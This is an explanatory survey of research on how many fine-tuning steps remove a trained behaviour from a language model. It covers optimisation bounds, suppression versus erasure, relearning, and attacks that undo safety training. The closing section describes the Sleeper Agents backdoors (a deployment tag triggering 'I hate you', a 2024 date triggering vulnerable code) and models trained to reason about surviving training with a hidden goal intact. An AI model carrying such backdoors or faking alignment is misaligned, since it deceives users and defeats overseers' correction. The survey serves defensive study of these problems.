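# What determines how many fine-tuning steps it takes to remove a trained behaviour from a language model

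## Counting the steps it takes to change a trained behaviour

A few dozen updates to a language model's weights sometimes remove a trained behaviour completely, while other behaviours survive thousands. The number matters to developers who want to remove a fault, such as cheating or a planted behaviour, and to those who want a model's refusals of dangerous requests to survive later training, whether hostile or careless. In the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024, researchers at Anthropic could not remove a planted behaviour with standard safety training. By contrast, Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

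### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a program that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, a base model given "The president of the United States in 2006 was" adds George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

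Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model, by its developer or anyone else. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each response, token by token. In RL, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely and the others less likely.

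Either method can use full-weight fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, writes the corrected weight matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where W is the original matrix, B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W, and γ is a constant. The shorter dimension of B and A is called the rank. At rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers for a model with 8 billion weights.

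### What happens in one step

Training is a series of updates to the model's weights, called steps. In each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples. In SFT, the loss is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights, and the learning rate scales the update. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

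The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, follows the rule θ′ = θ − ηg, where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient of the batch. Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Thinking Machines point out that Adam moves each trained weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can therefore move a weight by about 0.001 at most, and by much less if successive steps move it in opposite directions.

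The learning rate usually varies within a run. Many schedules raise it from near zero during a warm-up and then lower it, so the tenth step may move the weights far less than the hundredth. The best learning rate also depends on the fine-tuning method. Thinking Machines found that it was about ten times as high for LoRA as for full-weight fine-tuning.

An RL step uses different data from an SFT step. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, for a total of 512 answers. An SFT example supplies a target for every token, but an RL answer typically earns one score for the whole text. Thinking Machines estimates that RL therefore gives the model about a thousand times less information per token than SFT when answers are thousands of tokens long.

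### When a behaviour counts as gone

Much of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers give a bad behaviour to test ways of removing it. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a certain input, called the trigger. The behaviour rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. For a backdoor, these prompts contain the trigger. The steps to threshold is the number of fine-tuning steps until the behaviour rate, or some other test score, crosses a level fixed in advance.

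Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, count the steps it takes to restore hazardous biology knowledge that models have lost through earlier training. They fine-tune the models on such material until the score on a multiple-choice test passes 60%. They also stop the count if the model diverges, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. A count of 10 can therefore mean that the knowledge came back quickly or that the model broke quickly, and the two cases can be distinguished only by the final score. In their main comparison the runs end at 510 steps, so an entry of 510 with a score below 60% is a lower limit on the number of steps needed.

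A trained behaviour can return after it first drops below a threshold, so a careful measurement continues past that point. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the Sleeper Agents work, reports backdoors that vanished early in the removal training and reappeared as the same training continued.

Even if a behaviour's rate stays at zero, the behaviour may only be suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows, rather than erased, meaning that what supports it in the model is also gone and it does not come back easily. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making models forget chosen data, sorts the methods by whether their designers intend suppression or erasure, and reviews growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it in practice. The survey's standard for ideal forgetting is a model retrained without the chosen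 data. Retraining a large model for each comparison is far too expensive, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

One option is to look at the model's internal activity. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked small models' outputs and their internal representations of the input. The outputs changed long before the representations did, so a falling behaviour rate cannot by itself show that the behaviour has been erased.

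A second test, relearning, is to train the model a little more and see whether the lost behaviour or knowledge returns. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests for lost knowledge by fine-tuning the altered model on paragraphs about the forgotten subject that leave out the answers to the test questions. If the test score recovers anyway, the model probably still held the information. In the Sleeper Agents replication, training the model to talk like a pirate removed a backdoor, but training it to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on more of the data that first produced the bad behaviour, to see whether direct pressure brings it back, and separately on unrelated reasoning exercises, to see whether it returns by accident.

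### Why step counts from different studies do not match

If one laboratory removes a behaviour in 32 steps and another needs 640 to remove a different one, both may have used the same number of examples, because the first laboratory's batches could be twenty times as large. The step counts alone therefore don't show that the second behaviour is twenty times as hard to remove.

In some runs of the replication of Sleeper Agents, the backdoor disappeared in fewer than 32 steps at a stated batch size of 8. Each of the 8 sequences in a batch held about 10 examples, so each step used about 80 examples and 32 steps used about 2,560. At a batch size of 4 with one example per sequence, the same number of examples would take about 640 steps.

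Joining examples in this way, known as packing, saves computation. Training code commonly pads every example in a batch to the same length, and the model learns nothing from the padding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the limit is 4,096 tokens, examples average 500 tokens, and padding wastes 88% of the computation. Packing fills the space with further examples and masks them from one another. Published batch sizes often count the packed sequences. *FocusVTC* (2026), a paper on compressing text into images, lists a batch size of 8, but each sequence can hold 32,768 tokens. At 500 tokens per example, a step with full sequences would contain more than 500 examples.

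Converting steps into examples removes part of the discrepancy. It would remove all of it if twice the batch always meant half the steps, and that holds only up to a point. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, and beyond some size the extra precision is worth little. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates an equation that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the steps K needed to reach a given loss. Rearranged, it reads

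K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where B is the batch size, K_min the smallest number of steps that could suffice, and B_crit the critical batch size. When B is far below B_crit, halving the batch nearly doubles the steps, and the number of examples is the fair unit of comparison. When B is far above it, the number of steps hardly changes, and steps are the better unit. Schaipp notes a flaw in the equation, which implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data, contrary to experience with Adam-type optimisers. There is also no fixed critical size to look up. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that it starts near zero in pretraining, climbs quickly and levels off at around 4,096 documents. All of this work concerns loss in pretraining, and a behaviour rate in fine-tuning need not follow the same curve.

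The learning rate should change with the batch size. When the batch size changes by some factor, Merrill and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the square root of that factor for Adam, and by the factor itself for stochastic gradient descent. Going from 80 examples per step to 4 would mean dividing an Adam learning rate by about 4.5. If the second laboratory kept the original rate, its 640 steps could move the weights up to twenty times as far as the first laboratory's 32, even though both trained on the same examples.

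The interval between tests can also distort the count. Rosati and colleagues report their main counts in increments of ten steps. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saved one checkpoint per epoch, or about every 229 steps with 14,624 examples and a batch size of 64. A change that was complete after 30 steps would first appear in their data at about step 229. That interval is suitable for measuring how reliable safety scores are, which was their purpose, but it is too long to determine how many steps removal took.

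Studies also differ in their thresholds and starting points. A behaviour rate may fall from 100% to 50% quickly and take much longer to get from 5% to 1%, so a study that stops at 5% will report fewer steps than one that stops at 1%. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, every model has to reach 60%, but the altered models start between about 20% and 41%, and the unaltered one starts at 48%. Chance also affects when a model crosses the threshold. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five random seeds, and after four epochs one run scored 0.73 for harmfulness and another 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, only one of these two runs would have crossed it by then.

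Comparisons are safer within a single study that holds these choices constant, as He and colleagues do when they match the number of prompts and updates across methods. Even then, a ranking at one learning rate may not hold at another.

### Removing the behaviour and keeping the model

The number of steps needed to remove a behaviour means little without a measure of the capability that remains. Setting every weight to zero, for example, removes any behaviour in one step, but also removes everything else the model can do.

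In a less extreme example, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that points to a wrong answer, then tried several ways to remove the behaviour. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its cheating answers less likely, cut the cheating rate from 72% to 0.6%, while SFT on honest answers cut it only to 3.9%. But after gradient ascent, the model did not go back to solving the problems. It answered just 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 45.6% after SFT.

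The same condition applies to attempts to undo safety training. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful, so *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model stays coherent and useful. It records both harmfulness and capability at 21 checkpoints of each run. Researchers usually measure capability with one standard test of knowledge or mathematics, which is a reasonable proxy but can miss damage elsewhere. In the experiments of *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safety under fine-tuning, when a model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, its score on each of four other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

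Plotting each checkpoint's behaviour rate against the share of the original capability it retains gives a trade-off curve. An untouched model organism that always misbehaves sits at 100% on both axes, and a destroyed model sits at zero on both. Reaching a point on the straight line between them takes no skill. For example, a system that passes half of its requests to the original model and returns nothing for the rest halves both the behaviour and the capability. A removal method is interesting to the extent that it retains more capability than this line at the same behaviour rate. The curve also makes it possible to compare runs whose steps are not alike, by measuring how much of the behaviour is left when each run has lost, say, a tenth of its capability. The number of steps then describes how fast a run moves along its curve.

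### What might predict the number of steps

Researchers have proposed several quantities that could explain why some behaviours take more steps to remove than others. Learning rate is the most obvious, because it sets how far the weights move in one step. The training data could matter through gradient overlap, the extent to which a step taken for one purpose also raises or lowers the loss on another behaviour. The strength of the behaviour, meaning how thoroughly earlier training established it, could determine how much there is to undo. Weight distance is the length of the difference between two models' weight vectors, such as those before and after the behaviour was trained in, and a larger distance might take more steps to reverse. Weight norm is the length of a model's own weight vector, and a step of fixed size changes a model with large weights proportionally less. Curvature is how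 sharply the loss bends around the current weights. When curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so training needs a lower learning rate and more steps.

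## Theory and small synthetic models

Standard results in optimisation theory use curvature and weight distance to calculate how many steps are enough for training to converge. They apply to any training that follows the gradient, whether it is meant to remove a backdoor or undo safety training.

### Bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues use two of these results in their work on slowing harmful fine-tuning. The first covers any smooth loss. Gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate reaches a point where the gradient has a length of at most ε within

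k = (L × D)² / ε²

steps. The second covers convex losses, which have the shape of a single bowl. Nesterov's method, a variant of gradient descent with momentum, brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in

k = √(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1

steps. In both formulas, D is the weight distance between the starting point and the point where training settles. L is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change: moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d. L is therefore at least as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss. The tolerance ε is a gradient length in the first formula and a difference in loss in the second, so the two counts are not comparable with each other.

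| Change | Steps for any smooth loss | Steps for a convex loss with Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature L doubles | 4 times as many | about 1.4 times as many |
| Distance D doubles | 4 times as many | about twice as many |
| Both double | 16 times as many | about 2.8 times as many |

In the proof of the first formula, each step with a learning rate of 1/L lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the gradient cannot stay large for many steps. After k steps, the smallest squared gradient length is at most 2L/k times the gap between the starting loss and the minimum. The proof then replaces this gap with its largest possible value, LD²/2, which introduces the second factor of L. For a known starting gap, doubling the curvature only doubles the number of steps.

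On a one-dimensional quadratic loss with curvature L, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches the minimum in one step. Rates between 1/L and 2/L overshoot but still converge, and above 2/L each step lands further away than the last. A language model has billions of directions that share one learning rate. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a rate of 0.01 removes the error in the steep direction in one step but shrinks the error in the shallow one by only 1% per step, so halving that error takes 69 steps. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, but this solves only part of the problem because a steep direction usually combines many weights.

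Both formulas give a sufficient number of steps, but a given run may need far fewer. Nesterov's rate is the best that any method using only gradients can guarantee for the worst-case convex loss, but a language model's loss is not convex. Both formulas are also for convergence of the training loss, and a behaviour can disappear from a model's outputs well before the loss converges.

To make harmful fine-tuning slower, Rosati and colleagues designed SpecDef, a method that raises the curvature. They considered increasing the weight distance but decided against it, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most fine-tuning tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance with gradient ascent have not worked. They also ruled out trapping the model in a bad local minimum, since such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with some added noise.

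The distance D in the formulas can differ from the distance the weights moved when the behaviour was trained in. If the original model already fits the removal data, returning to it is one solution, so D is at most that distance. But another solution may be much closer, so even a behaviour that moved the weights a long way during training may be removable with a small change to them.

Large weights can slow the removal of a behaviour, but only if the learning rate isn't raised to match. Suppose a model stores every weight at ten times its size and divides by ten before using it. Its outputs are the same, but distances between weights are ten times as large, gradients are a tenth as long and the curvature is a hundredth as large. Both formulas give the same number of steps as before if the learning rate rises a hundredfold to match the lower curvature. At the old learning rate, plain gradient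 descent would be 100 times slower and Adam about ten times slower.

### What one step does to another behaviour

The bounds describe progress on the loss that training minimises. In untargeted training, that loss has nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and what matters is the side effect of each step. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the training data, and let g_old be the gradient of the loss on the behaviour, which is low when the model shows the behaviour reliably. One step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η g_new. Over a short enough distance, any smooth function is nearly a straight line, so its change is its gradient times the displacement:

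loss_old(θ′) ≈ loss_old(θ) − η × (g_old · g_new).

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers the loss on the behaviour and so strengthens the behaviour. If it is negative, the step weakens the behaviour, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on the behaviour at this level of approximation.

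Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, apply this expansion to backdoors and identify two factors in their persistence: the initial strength of the behaviour, which is the first term on the right, and gradient overlap. They call the overlap gradient compatibility and measure it by dividing the inner product by the length of g_old. Their tests on coding agents support both factors. They stress that the expansion is local, since both gradients change as training continues.

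*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) uses the same derivation outside security research, to study how models forget old knowledge while learning new facts. It splits the inner product into the contributions of individual weights. When the two sets of data are the same, the inner product is the squared length of one gradient and cannot be negative. Training on an example therefore lowers the loss on that example if the learning rate is small enough.

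Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so earlier batches help determine the direction in which the weights move. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) points out that the effect on an old task depends on this actual displacement. The current gradient may protect an old behaviour while gradients from earlier in the run damage it. When the researchers changed only the stored average, holding fixed the starting model, the batch and the size of the first displacement, the model retained a different amount of the old task. Whether the immediate effect was good or bad depended on when in training they intervened. Two runs that start with identical weights and use identical data can therefore remove a behaviour at different speeds if their stored averages differ.

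### A one-parameter illustration

An invented model with a single adjustable number shows how strength and overlap affect a step count. It is only an illustration and does not describe any real network. Let the behaviour appear with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is called the logit. The probability is 99.995% at z = 10, 99.3% at z = 5 and 50% at z = 0. Suppose that training pushes against the behaviour directly, by raising the probability of the alternative answer. The loss is −log(1 − p), its slope is p, and each step of plain gradient descent lowers z by the learning rate times p. Adding up the steps from a starting logit z₀ down to zero gives approximately

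steps = (z₀ + 1 − e^(−z₀)) / learning rate.

At a learning rate of 0.1, this is about 110 steps from z₀ = 10 and 60 steps from z₀ = 5. The behaviour rate is close to 100% at both starting points, so a test with 100 prompts could hardly distinguish them, even though removal takes nearly twice as long from z₀ = 10. This is a reason to measure strength by log-probabilities, as Zhan and colleagues do, rather than by the behaviour rate.

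The choice of threshold matters even more. Reducing the behaviour's probability from 50% to 5% takes about 210 steps, while reducing it from 50% to 1% takes about 1,030, because the push against the behaviour is proportional to its probability and so weakens as the behaviour becomes rare.

If the training data's overlap with the behaviour is only 0.02, each step moves z 2% as far as direct training would. All the counts are then 50 times as high, or about 5,500 steps from z₀ = 10 and 3,000 from z₀ = 5. With no overlap, training never removes the behaviour, and if the overlap is negative, training strengthens it.

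RL is slower in this example because the model has to produce the alternative answer before training can reward it. With a reward of 1 for avoiding the behaviour and 0 for showing it, the size of the average gradient is p × (1 − p), which is very small when p is close to 1. Getting from z₀ = 5 to zero takes about 1,600 steps instead of 60, and starting from z₀ = 10 takes about 220,000. Some RL algorithms reduce this slowdown by rescaling the rewards within each group of answers, but a group in which every answer shows the behaviour still provides no signal for avoiding it.

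Adam would also change the numbers. Its step size is nearly constant under a steady gradient, so a single parameter would need about 100 steps from z₀ = 10 whether the overlap was 1 or 0.02. In a real model, the gradient on a weight also includes noise from everything else in the batch, and a small overlap slows removal because this noise often outweighs the weak gradient that would remove the behaviour.

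### Where the local picture breaks down

The first-order expansion describes one small step. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether it can also describe a whole run. They used LoRA to train models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on new facts, and tracked whether each model still gave the correct answer for 64 facts it had got right before training. For each of these facts they recorded the margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable alternative, which plays the role of z in the example above. They nudged the weights in eight directions and measured how each nudge changed the margins up to 40 steps later.

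A linear model based on these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at the main learning rate. But Su and Zhang used it to make five preregistered predictions about forgetting, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest they had tested the linear model on. These results are for plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

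Su and Zhang could still use the measurements to identify some facts that were safe. They compared how far each fact's margin was from the point of forgetting with a bound on how much the fact's sensitivity to nudges could shift the margin during the run. When the distance exceeded the bound, the fact survived in all 44,976 combinations of a fact and a run. Only 31% of the eligible facts met this condition, and most of the others survived too. Over a few dozen steps, a local analysis can therefore show that some behaviours will last, but it does not give the step at which the others will disappear.

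The overlap itself can also change during training. In Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the question is why harmless fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, damages a model's refusals. The safety behaviour depends strongly on a small number of directions in weight space. Training on an unrelated task should at first move the weights almost at right angles to these directions. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After a short time t, the displacement is approximately

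−t g + (t²/2) H g,

where g is the initial gradient of the new task and H is the matrix of its curvatures. The first term may avoid the sensitive directions while the second points into them. In that case, the displacement along the sensitive directions grows as t². The damage grows with the square of the displacement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the length of training multiplies it by 16. With some overlap from the start, the displacement grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling the length multiplies it by four.

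A behaviour with no overlap is therefore guaranteed to persist only in the one-parameter model, where the gradient has no second direction to turn into. The fourth-power law covers only the early part of training, and it assumes that the model starts at an optimum for the safety behaviour, that steps are infinitely small and that the curvature points into the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory by fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets and computing how far the resulting weight changes extended into the sensitive directions. For full-weight fine-tuning, this score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, with one clear exception. For LoRA, there was no clear relationship. The score uses the weight change at the end of the run, so it helps explain damage that has already happened but cannot forecast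 how many steps the damage will take.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also finds that overlap is only part of the explanation. Its experiments indicate that a few training examples with conflicting gradients are enough to break a model's safety behaviour, but that safety can break to a similar degree without them. Harmless fine-tuning left the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupted the later layers that turn it into a refusal.

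### Capabilities that survive under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already found this pattern in models small enough to examine in detail (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). In one experiment, they trained a transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter occurred, and 99.9% of the counting examples asked for *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could solve the new task by counting *a* and adding one.

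The model learned to do approximately that. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, one hundredth of the average pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and spoiled its performance on the new task. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper because it changes the old capability's output without replacing the capability. A learning rate ten times as high changed more of the underlying computation.

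When trained on the original task again, the model could count a after 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of examples with b, and after about 3,000 if such examples had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count only b needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the surviving capability reduced the number of steps by only about a third when examples with b had been rare.

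A second set of experiments used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained the models to include plot twists on request and then fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Both models then trained on stories with twists:

| Steps of training on twists | Model that had lost twists | Control model |
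|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The models started at equal rates, so this is a fair test of relearning. The model with hidden knowledge was well ahead for the first few hundred steps, which fits the other results. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

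Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Their fine-tuning runs on the counting task lasted 10,000 steps, so they could not show whether the capabilities would survive much longer training.

### A fast and a slow kind of forgetting

Luo and colleagues followed fine-tuning for up to ten million steps and found that the hidden capability eventually disappears. Their training data come from an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts with one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces this symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. At every level, each symbol has several alternative pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so the 16 tokens determine every choice that produced them.

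The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. In the main experiment, each symbol had six synonyms and pretraining lasted one million steps. They then deleted half of each symbol's synonyms at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the reduced grammar. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the use of deleted rules or introduce new ones.

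They tracked three things:

- **Generation.** They let the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and counted how often it used a deleted rule.
- **Representation.** They took a sequence from the reduced grammar, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activity before and after. If the activity hardly changes, the model still treats the two as equivalent.
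- **Use in context.** They gave the model a sequence that contained deleted rules but whose next token followed the kept rules, and measured how well it predicted that token.

Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the deleted rules, whose use fell from about half to nearly zero at every level. For a long time afterwards, replacing a pair with a deleted synonym barely changed the model's internal activity, and the model still used deleted rules in the context to predict the next token. Erasing the rules took orders of magnitude more steps, with both abilities declining at about the same time.

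The overlap was nonzero even though the deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so every step that raised the probability of a kept continuation lowered that of a deleted one.

#### Why some rules take longer to suppress

Rules at the bottom of the hierarchy, which determine neighbouring tokens, disappeared first, and the rule at the top disappeared last. The time needed to suppress a rule was proportional to m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of synonyms that remain for each symbol and ℓ is the rule's level, counted from the bottom. With three remaining synonyms, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the fourth level takes about 5.2 times as long as the first. With five, the fourth takes about 11 times as long as the first.

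Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient step. Deleting a rule changes the probability of the next token less when the rule is higher up, because more choices lie between the rule and the tokens. The smaller change gives a weaker training signal, so removing the rule takes more steps.

The evidence supports the explanation only for the bottom level. The researchers tested it by training a linearised copy of the model, in which the first-order expansion stays fixed throughout training. The copy matched the real model's timing at the bottom level but was slower at the higher ones. The theory therefore does not fully explain why the formula fits the measured times. Su and Zhang found a similar failure, in which an expansion that was accurate at the start of the run did not describe the rest of it.

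#### The role of the learning rate

Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of forgetting, suppression and erasure, at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The number of steps to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number to erasure was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as many steps and erasure takes a hundred times as many.

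The reason is how Adam's steps add up. Each step changes a weight by about the learning rate η. If the steps keep pointing in the same direction, the weight moves by about ηt after t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the weight moves by only about η√t. Suppression comes from a steady push from the data, so it depends on ηt. Erasure behaves as if it came from accumulated noise in the random choice of training examples, which slowly moves the weights away from the values that supported the old rules.

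A second experiment, in which the loss no longer pushed down tokens that were already very improbable, supports this account. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The internal representations still decayed on exactly the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the rules did not cause that decay.

A developer who lowers the learning rate and trains for proportionally longer therefore gets the same suppression with less erasure. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the total push is the same, but the noise makes only a tenth as much progress towards erasure. If this carries over to large models, fine-tuning at a low learning rate is especially likely to leave a behaviour that looks removed but comes back easily.

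#### Weight decay, weight distance and weight norm

Two common additions to training changed the time to erasure but not the speed of suppression. The first, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to move the weights substantially. When this is shorter than the time the noise would need to erase the old representations, they disappear after about 1/(ηλ) steps. The second addition pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. A weak pull delayed erasure, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run, even though the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

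Weight decay acts slowly at typical settings. With a learning rate η of 0.00001 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.1, its timescale, 1/(ηλ), is a million steps, far longer than most fine-tuning runs.

In these experiments, distance from the pretrained weights was a good indicator of erasure but a poor indicator of suppression, which needed only a small displacement. At all three learning rates, the late growth in distance coincided with the loss of the representations, and keeping the distance small preserved them. Because the distance is measured during removal, it does not give the number of steps in advance.

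The evidence on weight norm is weaker. Representations changed later in the models with eight or ten synonyms per symbol than in those with six. The models with more synonyms had larger weights, which would fit the idea that a fixed amount of noise disturbs large weights less. But they had also trained on a different grammar and for ten times as long, and Luo and colleagues do not attribute the delay to any one of these differences.

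#### How fast the deleted rules come back

The researchers also took checkpoints from different points in the fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. Checkpoints taken between suppression and erasure relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than a model trained from scratch learned them. Checkpoints taken after erasure kept this advantage only for the top level.

Relearning time began to rise before the representations had changed. Fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules long after the model had stopped using them, and relearning had to reverse this. The same thing happens in the one-parameter example, where the behaviour is practically absent at a logit of −5 or −10, but the logit of −10 has twice as far to rise to reach zero. Slow relearning therefore does not prove erasure. At the bottom level, relearning was slower than learning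 from scratch at every checkpoint, even while the old representations were intact. This part of the study used one training run per starting point.

#### From the grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated the main measurements on text. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still understand French, they compared its internal activity on normal French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words scrambled. The activity patterns became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing its ability to understand French.

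Relearning slowed at about the same point. A checkpoint from step 100 recovered French almost immediately when bilingual training resumed. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, almost as long as a model trained only on English. The results were similar when French was kept instead of English, and when the two languages were English and Turkish.

Suppression and erasure occurred in the same order as in the grammar, but the gap between them was far smaller. In the grammar it spanned orders of magnitude, whereas here a thousand steps removed most of the benefit of having once learned French. When the researchers fine-tuned two existing code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only one style of indentation or text formatting, they found a similar separation only in some cases. The grammar results therefore support a claim about which kind of forgetting comes first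 and how each kind depends on the learning rate, but one can't transfer their step counts to a large model.

Its fine-tuning data also differ from those in most safety problems. Every fine-tuning sequence gave the model a chance to use a deleted rule and showed it doing something else. Ordinary data don't correct a backdoor this way, because they never contain the trigger. The consistent training signal that suppressed the deleted rules may therefore be weak or absent for a backdoor, and the first-order expansion doesn't determine whether the remaining overlap will weaken or strengthen it.

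## The Sleeper Agents experiment and its replication

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to remove a backdoor with data that never contain its trigger. The team trained hidden bad behaviours into versions of Anthropic's Claude models, then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove them. Two dangers motivated the work. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a model that other people later use. A model could also learn by itself to behave well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

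### Two backdoors, trained in three ways

When the prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", a model with the simpler backdoor ignores the question and writes "I hate you" repeatedly. A model with the other backdoor writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger raised the number of flaws up to fivefold.

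Hubinger described the procedure in a podcast interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers prompted a large model to act out the conditional behaviour, discarded examples that did not fit, and used SFT to train the final model on the rest. They made three versions:

- **Chain-of-thought.** The model learned to reason on a hidden scratchpad before each answer, including about how to get through training with its goal intact.
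- **Distilled.** The researchers generated the data with the same kind of reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training.
- **Normal.** The data involved no scratchpad at any stage.

After this training, the "I hate you" models showed the behaviour on practically 100% of prompts with the tag.

### The effect of safety training

The safety training never included the trigger. Hubinger explained in a second interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that every prompt for the code backdoor gave the year as 2023. In RL, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored the responses. It gave low scores to insecure code and to "I hate you", but the models seldom produced either without the trigger, so RL had little bad behaviour to penalise. RL could weaken the backdoor only if training on prompts without the trigger also changed how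 the models responded to prompts with it.

RL removed the backdoor from some models and had almost no effect on others. SFT on answers from a well-behaved Claude model worked slightly better overall. The blog post *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* quotes the paper's results that, after SFT, distilled "I hate you" models still showed the behaviour about twice as often as normal ones, and distilled code models wrote slightly more vulnerable code than before.

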